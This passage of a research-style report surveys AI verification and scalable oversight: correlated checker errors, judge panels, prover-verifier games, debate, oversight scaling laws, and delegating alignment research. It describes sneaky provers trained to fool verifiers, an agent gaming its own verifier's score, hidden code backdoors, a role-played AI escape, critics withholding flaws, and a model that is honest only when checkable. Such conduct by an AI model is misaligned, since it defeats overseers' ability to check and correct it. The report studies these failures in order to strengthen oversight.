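In these cases, no checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Stronger checkers helped most on problems of medium difficulty. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might do better on the same problems, but it would also have to check the work of current reasoners.

### Checking the same answer several times

A system can also require an answer to pass several checks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 30 percent of wrong ones. If each wrong answer has an independent 30 percent chance of passing each check, only about 1 in 400 (0.3⁵) will pass five checks. But if the same 30 percent of wrong answers pass every time, checks after the first won't reject any more of them.

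Han's formula covers both cases and everything between them. Let each wrong answer have its own chance α of passing one check. It passes k checks with probability α^k. Let m_k be the average of α^k over all the reasoner's wrong answers. Then a share p of all answers are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)m_k are wrong and pass, so the share of surviving answers that are correct is

r_k = p / (p + (1 − p)m_k)

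The table uses Han's example, in which half the answers are correct and the average α is 0.3. In the correlated case, two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Checks passed | Correct, if checks are independent | Correct, if checks are correlated | Chance that a surviving error passes the next check (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|
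| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 51% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 62% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 87% |

After five checks, the true error rate is about twenty times what the independence formula predicts. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so those left for the next check are harder to catch. These figures are synthetic. Han chose the correlation for illustration and had not yet measured it for a real reasoner and checker.

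When the checker has a complete blind spot, the share of correct answers levels off below 100 percent. If the checker always accepts 10 percent of the reasoner's errors, m_k can never fall below 0.10, however many checks the system runs.

| Accuracy of the reasoner (p) | Share of its errors in the blind spot | Highest possible share of correct answers | Factor by which checking multiplies the odds |
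|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90.9% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 98.9% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 94.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90.9% | 1.1 |

The first two rows differ only in the reasoner. The better reasoner leaves about 1 error in 91 accepted answers instead of 1 in 11, but unlimited checking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 10 in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from the reasoner. In the other rows, the better reasoner's remaining errors fall more often in the blind spot. When 90 percent of them do, its accepted answers are no more accurate than the weaker reasoner's, and checking raises its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

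Extra checks can make accepted answers less accurate if the checker also rejects correct ones. In another synthetic example, a single check accepts 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones on average. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are correct rises to 78.7 percent with five checks, then falls to 62.3 percent with twenty. This happens because some wrong answers pass almost every time but few correct ones do, so a long series of checks removes correct answers faster than the most deceptive errors. Han suggests that letting the reasoner try again avoids this problem, because a wrong rejection then only causes a delay. But the success formula from earlier in the report already allows for retries, and in it a lower τ still lowers the precision ceiling.

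A developer can estimate the correlation by running the checker twice on each error in a large set of known errors. Detecting a blind spot, an error that always passes, takes many more checks per error. An error with a 97 percent chance of passing each check passes five in a row 86 percent of the time, so it looks much like a blind spot. It passes 50 in a row only 22 percent of the time. Both tasks require a set of the reasoner's own answers that are already known to be wrong.

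### Panels of judges

Many systems take a majority vote among several language models instead of requiring every check to pass. If each vote independently has a 75 percent chance of accepting an answer, a majority of nine accepts it 95 percent of the time. If the chance is 25 percent, the majority accepts it only 5 percent of the time. A panel is therefore better than a single judge at catching errors that fool a few judges, but worse at catching errors that fool most of them.

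Iyengar found both effects in verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each vote came from a judge picked at random. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

| Nine votes compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 5% higher | 25% lower |
| Acceptance of correct answers | 3% higher | 7% higher |
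| Share of questions the system got right | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

Extra votes lower the precision ceiling whenever they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened across the pooled MATH-500 answers, and the ceiling fell on 61 percent of the individual questions. On GPQA, the ceiling rose on 86 percent of the questions. The largest GPQA gain, 4.8 points, came when the judges chose from 64 candidate answers. With four candidates, the gain was 1.2 points.

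A developer could not have predicted this from the panel, because the panel was the same in both cases. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Han cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

How much a second model adds as a checker depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

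CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49 percent and would pick the same wrong option on another 3 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent. If they actually agree on 76 percent, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones.

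Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51 percent against 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions). All nine judges still showed the bias after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. The bias was generally weaker in the larger judges.

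They also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This rate was higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or architecture.

Both measures treat all wrong options as equally tempting. But a question may have one tempting wrong option that every capable model chooses, even if the models have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this with a baseline for each question, based on how often other models agree when they are wrong. The adjustment helps show whether two models' errors have a common origin. It is less useful for choosing a checker, because a checker that makes the same mistake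 as the model it checks will miss the error, whatever the cause.

Forecasting errors are also strongly correlated across models from different companies. On 568 questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. This is true of people as well, but the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

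Models' errors can become more alike even if the number of shared errors stays the same. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert advice, divides a model's errors into those common to all models and those particular to one. It assumes, citing the two 2025 findings above, that progress removes the particular errors faster. Suppose every model fails on the same 2 percent of questions, and each also makes its own particular errors on 18 percent of the rest. Common errors are then about a tenth of each model's total. If the 18 percent falls to 3, the common errors make up about two fifths of the total, though their number hasn't changed. Asking a second model still catches most of the particular errors, but there are fewer to catch, and it catches none of the errors on the original 2 percent.

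### Combining weak checkers

A developer should give more weight to the verdicts of better checkers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) found that weights learned from plentiful labelled answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1 percent of the questions, weights learned the same way did much worse. Their system, Weaver, instead estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree with one another.

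Suppose half the answers are correct, and three checkers with independent errors are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. The first and second then agree on 74 percent of answers, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. If all three are better than chance, only one set of accuracies produces these agreement rates, so a developer can work out each checker's accuracy without any labels.

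If the second checker is replaced with a copy of the third, the two copies always agree, and each agrees with the first checker on 66 percent of answers. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 100 percent for the copies and 66 percent for the first checker, which is actually the best. The error arises because the calculation assumes that two checkers agree only when both are right or both are wrong by coincidence, but the copies agree on wrong answers because they share the same faults.

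Weaver uses a more flexible calculation and discards checkers that seem too poor to help, but the version Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe makes the same independence assumption. It also needs labels for about 1 percent of the questions, sometimes only five to ten, to estimate how often the reasoner is right.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the reasoner, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7 percent, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In Iyengar's analysis of the same released data, choosing the answer with Weaver's highest score gave 86 to 93 percent on MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent for selection by judges. But on GPQA, it did worse than a single judge. The developer would have needed some labelled GPQA answers to find this out.

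### Training a checker with reference solutions

A model that can't find the flaw in a long solution may find it easily with a correct solution beside it. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this to train a checker from a single model:

1. The reasoner attempts a training problem.
2. One copy of the model sees the attempt and a reference solution, and writes a verdict and feedback.
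3. Another copy sees only the attempt. Training pushes its output towards what the first copy would write, and also rewards correct verdicts.
4. On new problems, the second copy works without a reference solution. If it rejects an attempt, the reasoner revises it using the feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B answered science questions that it usually or always got wrong in earlier attempts.

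| Checker | Accuracy on the hardest questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained checker's scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, much like the over-optimisation described earlier. When both checkers accepted the same share of answers, the answers the trained checker accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones, the trained checker's comments still helped the reasoner more than the untrained checker's did.

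On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B with this checker reached 27.4 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for the four times larger Qwen3-32B. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had up to 20 rounds of revision while the larger one had no checker. Comparing checkers of different sizes is more informative about strength. A trained 4-billion-parameter checker did almost as well as the 8-billion one, with 26.4 percent. Before training, the smaller checker was no better than letting the 8-billion-parameter model check itself. At this scale, access to correct solutions during training made more difference than the checker's size.

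Wu and Raghunathan continued training an already well-trained reasoner while it gave itself feedback. Its accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7 to 29.8 percent, close to the 31.2 percent it reached with the trained checker's feedback. This training used no worked reference solutions, but it rewarded the reasoner only when its final answer was correct, so somebody still had to provide the correct answers.

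### Proof kernels and executable tests

A strong model can also write its answer in a form that a simpler, more trustworthy checker can handle, such as a formal proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel rechecks every step of the finished proof, so the software that found the proof can be large and buggy without making the check less reliable. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof.

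Software tests work similarly, since running a program shows what it does regardless of what anyone believes about it. But a test also needs the right expected result, and automatically generated tests can reject correct programs, as they did in Zhang's experiment. If a model writes the tests, they may reflect its own misunderstandings.

The model can instead look for inputs that need a trustworthy answer. In the leap-year task, it could write many different programs and run them on every year from 1800 to 2100. Programs that use the full rule would disagree with those that check only for divisibility by 4 on 1800, 1900 and 2100. A person could then look up 1900 in an almanac and add the missing test. If all the programs left out the century rule, they would agree on every year, and the person would have no reason to look up 1900.

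A reasoner can also exploit a check that runs code. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. If the agent claims that a certain input matters, the checker removes that input, retrains the model and measures the drop in performance. The score is roughly the average drop over all the agent's claims, so an agent could raise it by leaving out weak claims without improving its design. For example, if an agent makes eight claims, and removing the input causes a 4-point drop for two of them and no drop for the other six, the average is 1. If the agent makes only those two claims, the average is 4.

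The agent shortened its lists when told to, but did not discover the trick by itself. In another test, the agent could run the check before committing to its claims. On four of six datasets it then made fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, while its explanations became less faithful on data it hadn't seen. The experiment had only three runs per setting, and the scoring method may explain part of the decline in faithfulness. Still, the result suggests that a developer should withhold some checks from the reasoner until it has submitted its answer.

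### How much independent truth a repair needs

An obvious objection to having a model repair the checker is that someone has to know the repairs are right. A second model could check them, but then someone would have to check that model, which may have the same blind spots as the first. As the previous section showed, more reasoning can't supply information that is missing from everything the reasoner has.

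Every repair needs an outside source, as the objection says, but this doesn't imply that the source must judge every answer.

| Repair | What has to come from outside | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Combining weak checkers | A few labels, and checkers whose errors are mostly independent | Errors that fool most of the checkers |
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions to the training problems | Errors unlike those in training |
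| Proof kernel | A sound kernel and the right formal statement | Correct proofs of the wrong statement |
| Executable tests | Correct expected results | Errors on inputs that no test covers |
| Fresh labels | Someone who can mark a random sample of answers | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |

In most of these repairs, a small amount of correct information improves the checker's verdicts on many answers that no one has marked. The reference solutions in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments covered only the training problems, yet the checker also improved on new ones. The almanac entry showing that 1900 was not a leap year corrects the verdict on every program the reasoner writes that tests only for divisibility by 4.

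Fresh labels are the most general option. Suppose a person marks 300 accepted answers chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent or more, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so the rate is probably below 1 percent. The same sample size works whether the system has accepted ten thousand answers or ten million. The result applies only to answers like those in the sample, so the developer has to repeat the labeling after changing the reasoner.

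Labels can also help a developer decide how much checking to do. Iyengar used labelled answers from one set of tasks to choose how many answers to generate, which models to use and how often to check. On new tasks, the chosen plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan available. Every fixed rule he compared them with, such as always using the strongest model or always running the most checks, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

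Rare blind spots are harder to find. If an error affects 1 in 1,000 accepted answers, a random sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including it. A strong model can improve the odds by picking out suspicious answers for people to examine. But it will miss errors that don't look suspicious to it, and a sample of flagged answers can't show how common errors are overall. So the developer still needs someone who can tell whether answers are right to check a random sample.

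## Weak overseers judging stronger models

A very long proof or a large research project may be too hard for anyone to check unaided. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable model in such cases. Most of these methods use the model's own ability to make its work easier to judge, so they directly test whether a stronger reasoner can make a checker's approval better evidence that the work is right.

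### Interactive proofs

A person can check a claim about something she cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, he can only guess, with a 50 percent chance of being right each time. A false claim would therefore survive 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

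Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A good one has two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can almost always get the verifier to accept it.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of getting the verifier to accept it, however capable the prover is.

Completeness corresponds to a high τ and soundness to a low f†, the worst-case false-accept rate.

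*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) explains that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. The paper also cites a classic theorem, IP = PSPACE, which implies that a verifier with limited computing time can check any mathematical claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if settling it directly would take far longer than the verifier has. The verifier does this by asking random questions that a cheating prover cannot prepare for.

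The guarantee depends on the verifier working properly. Suppose the woman misremembers 5 percent of her coin tosses. An honest friend's answers then match her memory in all 20 rounds only 36 percent of the time. She can fix this by accepting the claim if at least 15 answers match. She would then accept more than 99.9 percent of true claims and about 2 percent of false ones. More rounds would reduce both kinds of error.

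A mirror behind her back is worse, because a friend who can see it will answer correctly every time, whatever colour the balls are. Then q is 1, so q^T is also 1, and extra rounds don't help, just as repeating a check doesn't help when the checker has a blind spot.

A simpler reason a language model can fail as a verifier is that it doesn't come up with the right questions. Sedoc and colleagues had one model defend an answer with a list of three to five separate claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The system reported only answers that the second model accepted and the first had never changed.

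| Test | Prover and verifier | Share of questions reported | Accuracy of reported answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

Answers that the smaller Claude model approved were more likely than rejected ones to be correct on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but less likely on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions. Based on the figures for that exam, the model approved about 23 percent of the correct answers and 33 percent of the wrong ones, so τ was below f. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

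A simpler method rivals even the good result. Asking Sonnet the same GPQA question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers gave answers to 72 percent of questions, with 91.5 percent accuracy. This took eight model calls per question instead of about three, but it needed no verifier. The two methods make partly different mistakes. Answers that were unanimous and also survived a stricter version of the questioning were right 96.3 percent of the time, but they covered only 54 percent of the questions.

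### Training a model to be checkable

Since a verifier can judge only what it can follow, developers can also train the stronger model to explain its answers more clearly. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first shows why this might be necessary. A team at OpenAI trained a model on school-level mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

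The team's alternative is a game between a large model that writes solutions (the prover) and a small one that judges them (the verifier). Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier rates highly.
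3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start again from their original state.

The sneaky role tests soundness. Without it, the verifier would learn only from the mistakes the prover happens to make, and its f could be low while its f† stayed high. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the system is complete and sound whenever neither the verifier nor the prover has a reason to change its strategy. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function and always finds its best response to the verifier, but real training guarantees neither.

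In practice, the verifier became harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and so did attackers that had not taken part in the game. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although only the small model had given feedback.

However, the sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge. Its early mistakes were often obvious, while a later solution might contain only one error, such as turning a phrase into the wrong equation. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is unsurprising, because the same training that teaches a model to write checkable solutions also produces a model that is good at writing deceptive ones.

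The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

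Checkability also came with lower accuracy, a tradeoff called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only for correct answers.

Kim and Lee propose splitting the job between two models. The solver trains only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and it must keep the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers. It receives the correct answer during training so that it can avoid arguing for it.

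| Model | Accuracy on school-level mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The split removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions, so it is unknown whether the split kept the benefit. They saw only that the solutions became shorter and better organised. The 22.3 percent may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is. The prover in that game had to write a checkable solution without first working the problem out, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of the gap.

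The solver is wrong 43 percent of the time, and the translator has to write up those wrong answers too. The training reward discourages the translator from making them unusually convincing, but that reward depends on knowing which answers are wrong, and both versions of the game used known answers throughout. The training can make a judge's work easier on new problems of a familiar kind, but neither experiment shows that it would work without known answers to train on.

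### Debate

An overseer can ask another strong model to find fault with a model's answer, instead of asking the first model to explain itself better. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two capable models argue in front of a weaker judge. A wrong answer often depends on one bad step, and a judge who could never have found that step alone may be able to check it once an opponent points it out. In the leap-year task, a critic would only have to tell the judge to run the program on 1900.

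*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a copy of that model acted as a critic and argued for or against the answer. The weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic, so the judge heard only the proposer's side.

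The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the claims themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
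|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two. In the three where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers (f fell) and rejected about as many correct ones as before (τ stayed roughly the same), so their approval became more informative.

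One of the successes involved a programming task about trees, which are networks that branch out from a root. The program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the task's sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program wrongly treated this case as possible, although the smallest total for three points is 5.

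In a failed case, the critic was also right to object that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. Its table of checks included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. The judge had tried to reconcile the two sides' claims without looking at the code.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at judging answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

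Judges benefited from a single specific objection they could test, but the back-and-forth of a debate added almost nothing. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange.

The results cover only five pairings, and some of the gain depended on how the instructions were worded. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the improvement in the larger Qwen pairing shrank, partly because the judge did better without a critic. The models also were not trained to win. A proposer that learns from the judge's verdicts might find errors that its critic cannot explain in a way the judge can check. A critic that is a copy of the proposer may also have the same blind spots.

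### People who expect the model to be right

Human judges have their own reasons for not checking. In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question alone, then discussed it with a language model and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right 75 percent of the time.

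Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55 percent on their own to 71 percent, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answers.

Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They shifted less towards the model's view. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the planned analysis found no reliable benefit. An exploratory analysis found that they were more often right when the model was wrong, but this result needs confirming.

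Recchia and colleagues then looked at the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. This kind of questioning would be much less useful against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, which is how Zhou and colleagues described the errors of stronger models.

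In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time. Each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which the model had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, so again neither group beat the model's 75 percent. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

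Confirmation bias would produce this result. People who expect the model to be right give more weight to evidence that agrees with it, so further research can strengthen a mistaken belief. An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the participants probably knew some answers that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

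A better model also makes useful oversight harder, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn by mistake. Suppose a person corrects 40 percent of a model's wrong answers but also overturns 10 percent of its right ones. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, the person raises accuracy to 77.5 percent. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the same person lowers it to 87.5 percent. An employer who looked only at accuracy would tell the person to stop interfering, which would bring accuracy back to 95 percent but leave nobody to catch the model's errors.

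### How success depends on the capability gap

In Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the aim was to measure how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

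1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance. A player rated 400 points higher wins about 10 games in 11.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general capability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The relationship differs from game to game, so a 400-point gap in general capability can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game's ratings.

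| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

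A Debate judge who picks the right side 51.7 percent of the time provides almost no information, since a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. If the judge is equally accurate whichever side is right, its approval has a τ/f of only about 1.07. Debate looks by far the best of the four games partly because players who act at random almost never win the other three.

This seems to conflict with the success of debate in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that their judges could see the whole task and test an objection directly. In the debates run by Engels and colleagues, the models argued for assigned sides, and the judge could not consult the source material. The two teams also used different models and measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

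The success rates in the table already assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers. A weak trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, like the chain of teachers that Burns and colleagues used in chess. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but the chain works only if every step succeeds.

Suppose that capability raises both sides' ratings equally in two invented games. Against an equally capable opponent, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the first game and none in the second. The overseer must cover a total gap of 400 points.

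| Number of steps | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Intermediate steps help a little in the first game, until the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. In the second game, they just make oversight worse. A chain of overseers can therefore only extend an advantage the overseer already has.

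In the backdoor game, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Working faults were no more likely to escape notice when a stronger opponent had written them. But these faults only had to pass automatic tests and were often obvious to people, so the result may not apply to serious attacks.

None of the percentages estimates the chance of controlling a real system. The models were following instructions to play a villain, and in the escape game another language model decided what happened. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates for chains of overseers from fitted curves rather than running the chains. They assumed that each step is independent of the others, which is doubtful if the models share blind spots. The results are more useful for choosing an oversight task. A good task is one that favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable,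 and in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

### Delegating alignment research

Some researchers hope to have AI systems do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. People would then have to judge research they could not have produced. The dispute over whether they can is largely about how much easier it is to check good work than to do it.

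John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that checking work often isn't easier than doing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, he would find that it was worse than it needed to be in some way he had never noticed. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects the same to happen with alignment research, where people who don't know what to look for will accept work with important faults that aren't obvious, and a more capable AI researcher will not change what they know to look for.

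Wentworth had already defended this view in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). Jonathan Paulson objected there that the argument "proves way too much", since most office work is delegated thinking. Nobody could design a whole iPhone or passenger aircraft alone, yet both work. Wentworth replied that delegation usually succeeds when the person in charge could have done any piece of the work, or when the product is standard enough for other experts to keep its makers honest. Neither condition held when his uncle paid for a custom app to keep track of his customers, and the result was a mess.

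Another commenter pointed out that some results are easy to judge even when they are hard to achieve. Anyone could see that Apollo 11 had landed on the Moon, and a trial can show that a vaccine works without explaining how. Wentworth largely accepted this, but both agreed that alignment research has no equivalent of the landing or the trial, at least for now. Wentworth concluded that people should improve their own understanding of the subject, because this increases the range of work they can delegate.

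Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, is the main representative of the other side. Its central reply is that the overseer doesn't have to find the flaws alone. Telling whether a large program has a security hole is very hard, but confirming one is usually easy after somebody has pointed it out. A strong AI system can search for flaws and people can confirm them. People can also refuse work that is too hard to check and ask for a clearer version. The three successful pairings in the debate experiments are examples of this working.

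But confirming one flaw doesn't show that no others remain. An overseer can keep having flaws found and fixed until the critic reports no more. At that point the work may be sound, or the critic may have missed a flaw or withheld one. Suppose there is an even chance that a piece of research has a serious flaw. If the critic finds and reports 90 percent of such flaws, a report of no flaws lowers the chance to 9 percent. If it finds and reports only 20 percent, the chance is still 44 percent.

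The dispute then depends on how many flaws the critic finds, and a stronger critic may well find more. Overseers can estimate this by planting known flaws, but real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Those who defend using critics have asked for an example of a security hole that remains hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. Sceptics answer that people would rarely recognise such an example, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

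Interactive proofs show that a weak verifier can sometimes establish the absence of flaws as well. In principle, it could check a claim that a program gives the right output for every input in an enormous but finite set. But someone has to state the claim precisely first. In Wentworth's counterexample, an AI system could give him a formal proof that a particular refrigerator was the best for him, but he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about what he wanted were correct. Similarly, if nobody can say exactly what it means for an AI system to be aligned, a sound proof checker cannot establish that a system is aligned.

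In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. One is to review the output itself, with or without help from other AI systems. The other is to examine the process that produced it, for example by studying how the AI system works and how it behaves on tasks where people can check the results. He expects output to be easier to evaluate in experimental research than in conceptual research, where there may be no experiment to settle a disagreement.

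Evaluating the process could avoid the problem of undetected flaws, since people often trust a source whose individual claims they cannot check. But this works only if the system behaves the same way on the research as on the test tasks. A system that could detect when people were able to check its answers might answer honestly only in those cases, like the model in the diamond-vault example that learned to predict what its overseers would believe.

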